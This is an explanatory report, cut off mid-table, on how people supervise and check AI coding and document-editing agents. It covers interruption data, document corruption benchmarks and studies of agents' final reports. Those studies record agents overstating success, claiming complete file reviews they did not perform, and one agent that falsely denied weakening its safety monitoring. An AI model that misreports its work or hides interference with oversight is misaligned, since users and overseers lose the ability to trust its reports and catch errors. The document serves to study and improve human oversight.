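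Anthropic's study of supervision, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), used data from people who had signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. New users, with around 10 sessions, interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%, where a turn is everything the agent does from a user's message until it next stops. The share of sessions in which every action was approved automatically also rose with experience, from about 20% among new users to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

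Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change of strategy: new users check each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, agrees that the shift is deliberate and not reckless. The Decoder is less convinced, and stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones.

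These figures can't show which reading is right, because they count interruptions per turn, and turns can differ in length. If a new user's turn contains 10 tool calls and an experienced user's contains 30, the new user interrupts once every 200 calls and the experienced user once every 333. The experienced user would then be supervising each action less closely, despite interrupting nearly twice the share of turns. A new user can also correct the agent by rejecting a prompt, which doesn't count as an interruption. The 9% is also an average, which could come from a minority who watch closely and a majority who hardly look.

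Still, experienced users interrupt more often, which suggests that at least some of them are following the run and have learned to recognize when the agent is going wrong. If they had switched off the prompts and stopped paying attention, they would interrupt less often than before. People rarely stop dangerous commands at a prompt, so following the run is probably a better use of their attention than approving every file edit, provided that the screen shows them enough to react to.

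Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic engineers' hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). This is compatible with the other trend, which compares users with different amounts of practice rather than the same group over time. But fewer interventions are good news only if the engineers were still watching the agent, and the figure doesn't show whether they were.

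The agent also gives users some help by stopping to ask questions. Claude Code does this more often than people interrupt it, and about twice as often on complex tasks, according to AgentLab's *Anthropic Research*. But an agent doesn't ask when it is reading the wrong "payment" folder and is fully confident that it's the right one.

The study also describes an older version of Claude Code, in which users began by approving most actions themselves and turned off the prompts as they gained experience. Since August 2026, an automatic checker has answered most of these permission requests on many plans, starting with the user's first session. New users on those plans now start with nearly the same setting as experienced users, but without the hundreds of sessions in which those users learned when to interrupt.

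### One person and many agents

People who run several agents at once can't watch any of them closely. Anthropic introduced agent view in May 2026 for users who had many terminal windows open and what it called an "overloaded mental ledger". Its documentation, *Agent view*, describes a screen that groups sessions under headings such as "Needs input", "Working" and "Completed". This is a sensible way to show which agent is waiting, but it doesn't show which has gone wrong. For example, an agent that has picked the wrong folder still moves from "Working" to "Completed".

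Suppose each agent works for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of careful attention. Six agents would take up all of the user's time in every 24-minute cycle, leaving none for watching them work. An automatic checker removes many of these interruptions, so one person can start more agents. But the user looked at each session only during those interruptions, and switching between sessions is still mentally tiring.

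Stopping several agents is also harder than stopping one. In February 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that the Escape key cancelled the main session but left background agents running, and a separate key stopped them all. A day later it fixed a bug that made Claude Code silently ignore the usual stop keys while background agents were running and the main session was idle. Summer Yue's run to her Mac mini shows why anyone who delegates to several agents should find out how to stop them before needing to.

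When agents instruct other agents, the user sees even less of the work. Before version 2.1.47, a bug sometimes made Claude Code return a background agent's raw transcript instead of only its final answer. The fix saved space in the context window, but it also means that the main agent normally works from what the other agent reports. Suppose the sales manager's agent asks one subagent for revenue and another for refunds. The second finds refunds for only two of the quarter's three months and mentions this at the end of its answer. The main agent may omit this caveat from its report, or the status screen may not show that part of the report. If three successive summaries each have an 80% chance of keeping a caveat, it reaches the user about half the time (0.8^3 = 0.51).

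An overnight run adds a delay to all this. Even in early 2026, the longest one in a thousand Claude Code turns lasted over 45 minutes, up from under 25 three months before, according to Resilient Cyber. In May, Anthropic added a way to keep Claude working towards a goal until a condition holds (Anthropic's *Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026* (2026) describes it), so the user no longer has to send the next message. What the user finds in the morning depends partly on settings that few people have looked at, as Anthropic's documentation shows:

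- A one-line recap appears when the user returns after a few minutes away. One line can't describe eight hours of work.
- Phone notifications for questions and permission prompts are off unless the user turns them on.
- A question waits indefinitely by default. The user can set a time limit, after which Claude Code carries on with whatever options the user had already selected.
- Claude Code deletes session files after 30 days, so a user who finds an error in last quarter's figures may no longer have the transcript of the run that produced them.

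For unattended work, a longer retention period and phone notifications are easy improvements. A time limit on questions is more doubtful, because it keeps the agent from stalling overnight but lets it guess.

### Displays tested with users

Companies have shipped most of their remedies, including counts, recaps and status screens, without published evidence that they help anyone catch mistakes. Researchers have tested a few other remedies.

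*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) tries to show how a change fits into the whole project. Beside the usual chat, its interface draws the project as a graph of at most eight main modules, labelled by function rather than file name, with arrows such as "feeds into" between them. A module blinks while the agent reads or edits its files and stays highlighted after a change. The user can click on a module to see its features or request a change there. In an expense tracker, for example, a user who had asked for a fix to duplicate detection would see at once if the agent was also changing the budget alerts. File names used to reveal this kind of wrong turn, and the graph shows it in a way that people who don't know the files can also understand.

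The researchers randomly assigned eight developers to work with the graph and eight to work with the chat alone, on three tasks that built on each other. Everyone finished every task, and the two groups scored about the same on the main test of how well they understood the project. The graph group showed more understanding of how the project's parts related and kept a steadier pace from task to task. The graph group also reported higher mental demand, lower effort and less trust in the agent.

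With eight people per group, any of these differences could be chance. Lower trust may be a good sign if people who saw more of the agent's work judged it more critically, but the study can't show that their judgment was more accurate. Developers used the graph mainly to inspect the project and the changes. They still gave most instructions in the chat and checked the work with ordinary tools. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, generates the graph, deciding what the modules are and which files belong to them. If it assigns a file to the wrong module, the graph is wrong and the user is unlikely to notice.

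An experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which Chou and colleagues cite, suggests that choosing the right detail matters more than showing more of it.

| What users saw | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A graph of the project with changes highlighted | 16 developers working with an agent | Similar overall understanding, better grasp of how parts relate, less trust |
| Highlights on code that was likely to need editing | Code completion | Faster and more targeted edits |
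| Highlights on code the model had found improbable | Code completion | No such benefit |

The helpful highlights directed people to something they could act on, as did the approval prompts in which Hossain and colleagues stated the combined consequence of an action. Highlighting words the model was uncertain about didn't help, presumably because an unusual word is often correct.

None of these studies tested people following a long run, let alone six at once. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest displays that flag unusual run times and show what the agent has in memory. These would at least give developers reliable versions of the cues they now improvise, but nobody in the study tried them. For now, the easiest precaution is to turn file paths on and watch the first minute or two of each run. By then the agent has usually chosen where to look, and the user can correct a wrong choice before the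 agent bases any work on it.

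## Having an agent edit the same documents many times

Watching the first minute of a run helps less when the job is twenty short runs on the same file. A charity's treasurer might have an agent split the accounts by category on Monday, convert them to euros on Wednesday and merge them again for the auditor on Friday. Each run starts from the previous run's output, so if a payment goes missing on Monday, it will be missing from every later version.

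This kind of damage is hard to measure because someone would normally have to write out the correct document after every edit, and for specialised files that would take a specialist.

### Edits paired with their opposites

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) avoids the need for correct answers by pairing every edit with an instruction that reverses it. A perfect model would return the original document, so any difference is an error. The Microsoft researchers released their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, in April 2026. It has 310 work environments from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and Python programming. Each environment contains real documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, usually five to ten pairs of edits, and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that the edits don't need, because real folders contain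 such files.

One environment uses the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. In one pair of edits, the model splits the ledger into a separate file for each expense category, then merges them into one ledger in date order. Other edits split the ledger by who was reimbursed, convert the amounts to euros or rewrite it in the format of another accounting program. The environment also includes files the model doesn't need, such as the chart of accounts and the expenses policy.

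Every instruction goes to the model in a new session, with no memory of the earlier ones. An edit and its reversal make one round trip, or two interactions, and the main experiment ran ten round trips on each document. The score after k interactions is

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ)

where s is the original document, ŝ is the document after k/2 round trips, and sim is a similarity between 0 and 1. The researchers call this the reconstruction score and report it as a percentage.

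### Comparing meaning instead of wording

A character-by-character comparison would penalise harmless changes and give too little weight to serious ones. The researchers therefore wrote a parser for each field, a program that turns the text into structured data, and compared the data. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g doesn't affect the score, but writing 800 g lowers it a lot. For the ledger, the parser extracts the entries, so a wrong amount should lower the score but an extra blank line shouldn't.

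The researchers also tested a much easier method, asking a model whether two documents match. On pairs of similar length, GPT-5.4's ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the parsers' scores, and model judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly. The treasurer therefore shouldn't rely much on a second model's opinion that the new ledger matches the old one.

The score measures only whether content survives, so a model can make a wrong edit and still score 100%. If it files a pizza bill under travel and then merges the categories again, the ledger is intact, but anyone who used the travel file in between had the wrong total. A model could also score 100% by changing nothing. To test for this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 edits. It classified 93.8% as real attempts, but about one in six covered only part of the instruction, so the scores may be somewhat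 too high.

### How much the documents lost

The table shows five of the 19 models. The last column assumes that every round trip destroyed the same share of the remaining content as the first.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | After 20 at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55% |
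| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 41% |

The three best models lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average across all 19 models was about half. IT Brew's *Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows* reports that the top systems corrupted data about a quarter of the time, but the 25% is the share of content lost, not how often losses occurred.

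The researchers call a model ready for a field if it scores at least 98% after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, was ready in 11 of the 52 fields. Python was the only field in which most models (17 of the 19) were ready. Models generally did better on repetitive, structured files than on ordinary prose.

GPT-5.4's score fell 5.7 points in the first round trip, to 94.3%, but only 0.6 points in the last. If it had kept losing the same proportion on every trip, it would have scored 56% after ten (0.943^10), but it actually scored 71.5%.

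Part of the reason is that most environments have fewer than ten pairs of edits, so the later round trips repeat earlier ones. In a separate test on one environment per field, GPT-5.4 scored 87.1% after repeating a single pair ten times, but 66.9% when the edits varied. So a treasurer who has the agent do the same conversion every week probably runs less risk than one who asks for something different each time.

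Averaging also produces some of the slowdown. Suppose half the documents never lose anything and the other half lose 11.4% in every round trip. The average is 94.3% after one trip and 65% after ten, even though no document's rate of loss has changed. The average then understates the loss for someone whose document is in the half that loses content. The losses didn't stop, and when the researchers extended the test to 100 interactions, GPT-5.4 fell below 60%.

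Early scores were a poor guide to later ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were within half a point of each other after two interactions and almost 16 points apart after twenty. Gemini 3 Flash started 6.4 points behind Mistral Large 3 and finished slightly ahead. But the three best models after two interactions were also the three best after twenty, and GPT-4o had already lost more than half the content after two. A short trial can therefore rule out a bad model, but it gives little indication of how well a decent one will hold up.

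### A few large errors

Most of the damage happened in sudden drops, although the averages suggest a steady decline. The researchers counted a critical failure whenever a document lost at least 10 points in one round trip, and these failures accounted for about 80% or more of each model's total loss. With GPT-5.4, 14% of runs had a critical failure in the first round trip and 55% had at least one by the tenth. The other 45% got through all twenty interactions without one, so a treasurer whose first twenty edits went well has learned little about the next twenty. In the runs that had critical failures, those failures removed about 48 points on average.

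A loss of 10 points often wouldn't be obvious. If the agent misread the instruction to convert the ledger and applied the wrong exchange rate to every reimbursement, that one mistake would damage dozens of entries, yet the file would have the same number of lines and every amount would look plausible. Weaker models mostly lost content by deleting it, which accounted for 70–73% of the damage by GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano. Deletion accounted for only 22–27% of the damage by the two Claude 4.6 models, and the rest was content that was still there but wrong. A user is less likely to notice wrong content than a file that has shrunk.

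The model had more trouble splitting, merging and classifying than making local changes such as editing a string of text. This is plausible because, to split a ledger, the model must decide where every entry goes and copy each one correctly, including the hundreds that should stay the same.

Long documents lowered scores, and the effect grew with repeated editing. In a test on five list-like file types, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% after twenty interactions on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. After two interactions, the gap was only about seven points. Irrelevant files also did more harm over time. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two interactions and 6.3 points after twenty.

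### Whether real systems would do better

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test that doesn't measure task success or user outcomes. The researchers write that it isn't evidence that AI lacks practical value at work, and that production systems can reduce the damage by checking the work and using tools built for a particular field. That is reasonable, but they give no measurements of how much this helps, and Microsoft sells such systems.

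The study also tested four OpenAI models with tools that let them read, write and delete files and run Python code. After twenty interactions, they scored about 6 points lower on average than without tools. The gap was about 3 points for GPT-5.4 and about 9 for GPT-4.1. The models took in two to five times as much text with tools, and they often wrote out whole files anyway.

In the Hacker News thread *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, Simon Willison objected that reading a file and writing it back is "just round-tripping with an extra step". Modern coding agents have commands that replace one passage without changing the rest of the file. Another commenter argued that a person who had to reproduce a whole document with edits would do even worse. The study did not test people, but a person would presumably cut and paste the ledger entries instead of retyping them.

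Willison's objection is strong for small changes, because if the treasurer wants one payment corrected, a replacement command can't damage the other entries. The objection is weaker for edits like splitting the ledger, where every entry has to move. The agent would need to decide which category each entry belongs to and have a program copy the entries unchanged. GPT-5.4 could have done this in Python, but it wrote files directly about as often as it used code.

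*Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) tests a similar division of labour on configuration files. It reports that even frontier models are unreliable at writing diffs, though they rewrite whole files faithfully most of the time. It recommends that the model name the field and the new value and that an ordinary program make the change. This guarantees that the change is applied correctly, but the model can still choose the wrong change, and the method only handles single values so far.

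Checking an agent's work and sending back failures for revision can help too. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026), GPT-4.1 wrote clinical notes, and a verifier sent back those that failed its checks. The share of notes that passed rose from 74.8% to 98.4%, with 1.28 rounds on average. The same kind of check guided the revisions and decided whether a note passed, so passing notes could still contain errors that it can't detect. The notes were also new documents, not ones that had already been edited many times.

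These results suggest that 25% is too pessimistic for a good agent making small edits today. They provide little evidence about repeated restructuring, where DELEGATE-52 found the most trouble.

### Word, Excel and PowerPoint files

DELEGATE-52 uses only plain text, apart from a small experiment with images in which the best models scored about 30% after twenty interactions. Office files have a further problem, because much of what matters in them isn't visible on the page. A spreadsheet cell that shows 4,200 may contain a formula or just the number, and only the formula will update when someone corrects an entry it uses.

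*DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 210 jobs involving Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files. A program checked each finished file, including whether the parts outside the job had stayed intact. The best combination of model and harness, GPT-5.5 in Codex, passed 67% of the jobs. The harness mattered a great deal, which supports Willison's point. GPT-5.5 passed 14% with a fixed set of document functions and 52% with a command line. In Codex, written guidance on handling each file type raised the pass rate by only two percentage points.

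On long, tightly connected Excel jobs, success fell almost to zero. Jiang and colleagues attribute most failures to three causes. Agents finished individual edits but lost track of the whole document, accepted results that looked right without checking the underlying calculations, or destroyed structure, for example by replacing formulas with plain text. This last kind of damage is especially harmful in a file that is edited many times, because the totals stay correct until someone changes a figure, perhaps weeks later.

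Some edits are lost. A Word document is a compressed bundle of smaller text files, and *WordInferBench* (2026) describes agents that unpack the bundle, edit a file and repack it. If the repacking breaks an internal reference, Word may reject the document or drop the change without warning. The agent can then truthfully report an edit that the user will never see. Opening the file in Word is a better test than having the agent read its own edit back.

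A similar problem arose in *PPTBench* (2026), where coding agents rebuilt images as editable slides. One reconstruction by GPT-5.6 Terra scored 95.5 out of 100 even though it changed the fill colour of all 13 coloured shapes. That change would matter little in a decorative diagram, but it would be a serious error if the colours showed which projects were late.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had models revise essays that people had written in 2021. Even when told to correct only the grammar, the models significantly changed the essays' meaning. The researchers measured meaning with a numerical representation of the text, which may also pick up some changes of style. The models' revisions moved the essays in the same direction, whereas human revisions were smaller and more varied. Such shifts probably add up over repeated edits instead of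 cancelling out.

An agent can also change too little. *EditPropBench* (2026) tests whether a system updates dependent claims when one fact in a scientific manuscript changes. If a study's sample grows from 40 people to 4,000, for instance, a later remark about its "limited sample" is no longer true. The strongest system missed roughly 30% of the harder cases of this kind. Comparing the two versions wouldn't reveal these errors, because the agent left the faulty sentences unchanged.

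There doesn't seem to be a published rerun of DELEGATE-52 on the GPT-6 or Claude Fable models. They would probably do better, since the score after twenty interactions rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later. Other tests suggest that they would still make mistakes. On Surge AI's GDP.xlsx, which tests whether models can draw dependable answers from professional workbooks, Gemini 4 Argon leads with 38.3%, while GPT-6 Astra scores 22.9%. GDP.xlsx tests reasoning about spreadsheets, so it is only weak evidence of whether the models would damage one.

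The good result for Python came from reversible edits, and repeatedly adding to a program is evidently much harder for agents. Snorkel AI runs a benchmark in which agents extend the same code through a series of checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints across 36 problems. GPT-6 Astra, in Codex at a high effort setting, met the core requirements at 69% of the checkpoints but passed the strictest measure at only 16%.

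### Where to put the checks

Shortening the chain of edits is often the best step. If the treasurer needs the ledger by category, in euros and in another program's format, the agent can make each version from the original, so that each has the errors of one edit instead of three. This doesn't work when each edit builds on the last, as in a report that goes through ten drafts, but many chains exist only because the latest file happened to be open. It also helps to give the agent only the files it needs, and one month of the ledger at a time if the job allows.

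When a chain of edits is unavoidable, the timing of the checks matters. If one error occurs at a random point in twenty edits and the treasurer checks only at the end, an average of nine or ten later edits will build on it. With a check after every fifth edit, the average is two. Since large losses happen suddenly, and models find restructuring harder than local changes, it makes sense to check straight after each split, merge or conversion, and less often after small corrections.

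The check should compare the new file with the last version that someone verified, using an ordinary program where possible. Shanti Greene of the AI company AnswerRocket recommends word counts for documents that shouldn't change, according to IT Brew. Word counts catch deletions, but the better models mostly alter content without deleting it. For a split ledger, the treasurer can borrow the benchmark's method by recombining the category files with a spreadsheet or short script, sorting both versions by date, and listing every entry that appears in only one. This finds every missing or altered entry within seconds. It won't catch an entry in the wrong category, such as the pizza bill under travel, so someone still has to skim the categories.

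A harness can also save an edit only if it passes the check. *PatchWrite* (2026) does this for scientific manuscripts, and also keeps edits small and locks the citations and numbers. The file on disk is always the last version that passed, so the next edit never builds on one that failed. For a ledger, the equivalent rule is that the number of entries and the total must not change unless the treasurer asked for it.

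Prose has no total to compare between drafts, so for a report in its tenth draft, the treasurer can ask the agent for a list of proposed changes instead of a new document and accept them one by one. This prevents unrequested rewording, but an edit can still leave outdated claims elsewhere in the report. After any change to a figure or a date, someone who knows the report has to look for the sentences that depended on the old value.

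## Checking the finished work

A treasurer can compare a new ledger with the last verified version. Most delegated jobs have no earlier version to compare with, so the user usually starts with the agent's closing report. This typically describes what the agent changed, which tests it ran and whether the job is done. The report is quick to read, but it isn't an independent check because the model that wrote it also did the work.

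### What agents get wrong in their reports

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports by coding agents from real programming sessions with the records of what the agents had done. Of these reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the records supported, and 57 contained three or more. The sessions came from developers who had chosen to publish their logs, so they may not be typical of work inside companies.

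The researchers also sorted by type 339 claims that a user challenged and the agent then conceded. Some claims fall under more than one type, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

| Type of error | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent reported that all changes to a page were in place, but some of the page's controls still worked the old way |
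| Misreported observation | 13.3% | An agent reported "All clean" after cutting a code checker's output down to a summary line that didn't show this |
| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent player without any test that isolated it |
| Evidence from the wrong place | 8.3% | An agent reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the health result belonged to an older version |

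These errors are hard to spot because the reports also contain real evidence. In one session, an agent reported "Done" after its changes passed 225 tests, but it had uploaded them to the wrong copy of the project, so the proposed change the user wanted updated stayed as it was. In another, an agent tested a plug-in with a stand-in for the real program. The plug-in started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user it should start normally, but it froze when the user tried it.

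Users sent an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out a disputed claim. The agent's recorded working time averaged 12.7 minutes, but the median was 5.6 because a few disputes went on much longer. These times exclude the user's reading and typing.

An agent can also mislead by leaving things out. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit of a billing service. The files fitted into every model's context window, and the prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. A file counted as opened if a single line unique to it had reached the model. Agents still left at least one file unopened in 68% of 1,140 runs.

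The agent claimed to have covered everything in 53% of these incomplete reviews, didn't mention the gap in 27%, and admitted that the review was partial in only 20%. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. The researchers used large sets of files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce this behaviour, so the rates apply to long, tedious reviews and not to everyday jobs.

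AI companies also track false reports in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. According to the agency Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries for Fable 5, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. But Smyth and colleagues found that Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of its 100 runs, so a low rate on one test is weak evidence of honesty in a different kind of job. They also note that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work.

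Tang, Chen and colleagues searched 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work (*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, 2026). They found 16,118, of which 22.6% involved an inaccurate report by the agent. This share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but the number of such moments per user message fell, so false reports didn't necessarily become more common. The growth also wasn't statistically significant when code editors and the command line were analyzed separately. The study could count only errors that developers noticed, so it misses false reports that convinced them.

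An agent's admission of failure seems to be much more trustworthy than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, identified nine final reports that the record didn't support, and all nine were claims of completion. None of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion conflicted with the record, though with so few reports, up to about 13% of such admissions could still be wrong. A user with only a minute should probably believe the list of unfinished items and spend the time checking the claims of success.

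Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may cause the problem. If a grader sees only the final answer, a model may score lower for admitting gaps than for claiming the work is complete, and so learn to claim completion. They didn't test this explanation.

### An experiment with silent errors

Reading the report sceptically helps only if the user can find what is wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, the code failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the last two, the code passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements, which is called a silent error.

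Participants had to pass the checks before handing in a task, but were told in the instructions that these covered only basic functionality. They could also read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, question the agent and reread the requirements. After the first three tasks, they saw how their solutions had done.

In the 71 tasks with silent errors and usable results, participants fixed 28 of the errors (39%) and missed 43. They handed in 34 of the 43 faulty solutions with a confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 for the errors they fixed and 4.12 for those they missed, so their confidence gave almost no indication of whether they were right.

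Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on the tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the difference is presumably time spent correcting the error. On the tasks they got right, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62%, compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Gaze and heart-rate measurements didn't reliably separate the two groups of tasks.

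People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked indicated whether they had caught an error better than their confidence did, but only when compared with their own usual ratings. Of the 16 people who fixed one silent error and missed the other, 10 rated their checking as more thorough on the one they fixed, and one rated it as less thorough. Asking "Did I check this more carefully than usual?" is therefore more useful than asking "Am I confident?"

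Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents had no measurable effect on how many they fixed. People who often delegate work presumably learn how to give instructions and which tools to use, but the errors in this study were in programming logic.

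Most users who missed an error had tried to check the finished work. The table shows the progress of the 71 tasks from the first extra check to the repair.

| What participants did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Received code with a silent error | 71 |
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Got a result that exposed the error | 35 |
| Understood what the result meant | 30 |
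| Fixed the error as a result | 26 |

Participants fixed two more without a check of this kind. The largest drop-off was between checking at all and checking something specific to the task. In five cases, participants had the evidence in front of them but didn't recognise it.

In the second round, participants fixed 51% of the silent errors, up from 28% in the first. They made extra checks equally often in both rounds, but the later checks exposed the error more often, and participants more often understood the result. Seeing their first results may have helped, and so may practice. One participant began to suspect a trap after failing a task that had seemed to go well.

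### The billing task

The billing task shows what a check specific to the task looks like. The agent had to write a function that adds up each member's charges. Cancelled charges should count for nothing and refunds should reduce the total, but the agent's code ignored refunds as if they were cancellations.

Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code might not expose this error. A test with a cancelled charge would also pass, because the code is right to ignore cancellations. But if a member has one approved charge of $40 and a refund of $40, the total should be zero, and the faulty code returns $40. A test with one refund is enough to find the error, provided that someone thinks to include it.

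The same approach would have worked in the other tasks, but participants found some errors much harder than others.

| Task | Silent error | Case that exposes it | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |
| Class tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags in the last step | The same tag in different capitals | 6 of 12 |
| Waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | An earlier request listed later | 5 of 11 |
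| Equipment status | Keeps a machine's first listed reading, not the latest | Readings out of order | 4 of 12 |
| Attendance | Drops members who attend more than one class | One member in two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Timetable | Merges classes that only touch | One class ending as the next begins | 1 of 12 |

In the timetable task, the code would give the right result for two classes that clearly overlap or two classes an hour apart. Only classes that share a boundary, such as 9 to 10 and 10 to 11, would reveal the error. A good test case is one where the user knows the right answer and a likely mistake would change the code's output.

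This also works for office jobs. The sales manager who asked for revenue net of refunds can pick a customer who received a large refund, look up the correct figure and compare it with the summary. A customer without refunds would have the same figure whether or not the agent subtracted refunds.

### Vigilance after a visible failure

Some participants reported that a visible failure made them check later work more carefully. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors (50%) in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. This fits the idea that a single success is enough to restore trust, but the second result comes from only six people. Overall, participants fixed 39% of the silent errors that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after. Dissanayake and colleagues call the effect suggestive, and it needs a larger study.

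The experiment also differs from real work. The tasks were single functions, the researchers planted the errors, and participants faced no consequences for submitting faulty code. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't justify much effort. Developers who have to maintain the code may check more carefully. But four of the six solutions were faulty, which gave participants more reason for suspicion than most people have with a good agent, and a single function is much easier to check than a change across twenty files. The 39% is therefore not a reliable estimate for real projects. The experiment is more convincing as evidence that people can check actively, feel sure and still miss an error that one well-chosen input would reveal.

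### Comparing ways of checking

| Way of checking | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the changes | Faulty logic and edits nobody asked for | Work that the agent should have done elsewhere |
| Tests written before the work | Departures from requirements that someone wrote down | Requirements that nobody thought of |
| Trying edge cases | The particular mistake the user has in mind | Mistakes the user didn't think of |
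| Asking the agent | Forgotten items, if the question is specific | Misunderstandings that the agent still has |
| Using a second model | Claims that conflict with the transcript, and some defects | Problems in files it doesn't open |

Software teams traditionally check work by reading the changes, which takes longer when somebody else wrote the code. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues compared it to reading another person's handwriting. Developers also felt they had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code. One developer still approved every line in larger systems, since colleagues relied on him to know how the code worked.

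A list of changes shows only what the agent edited, so even a careful reader can miss a line that it should have edited. In a session that Yang and colleagues describe, a user wanted a search page to show more results, and the agent raised the default limit from 100 to 20,000. The edit was correct, but the page still requested 100 results each time, so users would have seen no difference. The line that needed changing was in a part of the program that the agent hadn't touched, so it would not have appeared in the list.

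A user who writes tests before the agent starts can't be influenced by its solution. If the billing brief had included a test with a charge, an equal refund and an expected total of zero, the faulty code would have failed at once, and the agent could have corrected it without help. One developer in the interviews thought nobody would need to look at the code if the tests captured everything the product's designers wanted. He added that people have to review the tests and take full responsibility for them.

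An agent can also write the tests for its own work, but people are poor at judging them. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions with AI-written assertions. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of the result. The programmers identified 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, about what guessing would achieve. They were about equally confident in both cases.

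One of the researchers' examples is a function that should report whether any two numbers in a list are close together. The AI-written assertion compares only numbers with different values. If the only close pair is the same number appearing twice, the function would correctly report that two numbers are close, but the assertion would reject the answer. An agent told to make the test pass might then break correct code.

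Explanations in plain English didn't help the programmers overall, and poor explanations raised their confidence from 3.99 out of 5 with no explanation to 4.25. The assertions came from models several years old, and current models would make fewer mistakes, but the study is mainly about how well people recognise mistakes. Examples that give an input and an expected result are probably easier to judge, because the user can work out the answer independently.

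Trying edge cases has the best direct support, since 26 of the 28 repairs in *Looks Fine to Me* followed a check of a risk specific to the task. This depends on the user knowing what could go wrong, which may be why skilled programmers did better. Someone with less knowledge can still go through the brief and write one test case for each requirement that the supplied example leaves out. One participant did this for the rule about capital letters and found that the code failed.

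Asking the agent whether its work is correct is the quickest check, but often the least informative. In 23 of the 71 tasks with silent errors, participants' extra checks stayed generic, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its work without naming a risk. The agent judges its work using the same interpretation of the request that it used to do the work, and it may repeat itself. OpenAI has described an agent that falsely denied weakening its safety monitoring.

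A specific question works better. "Show me the total for a member with a charge and an equal refund" produces a number that the user can judge. Asking for the evidence behind each claim also helps. Yang and colleagues suggest that reports should name the version the agent tested, the conditions of the test and what remains unchecked. An accurate report on the plug-in would have mentioned the 19-millisecond test and the fact that nobody had yet tried the plug-in in the real program. The researchers haven't tested whether such reports lead to better decisions, but a user can easily request them in the original instructions.

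### A second model as reviewer

A second model can check the agent's report, the work itself or both. Checking the report is easier because the reviewer can compare each claim with the transcript. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and transcripts and tried two methods. They either asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims or had it check the claims one by one, guided by the types of error they had found earlier.

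| | Plain request | Guided check |
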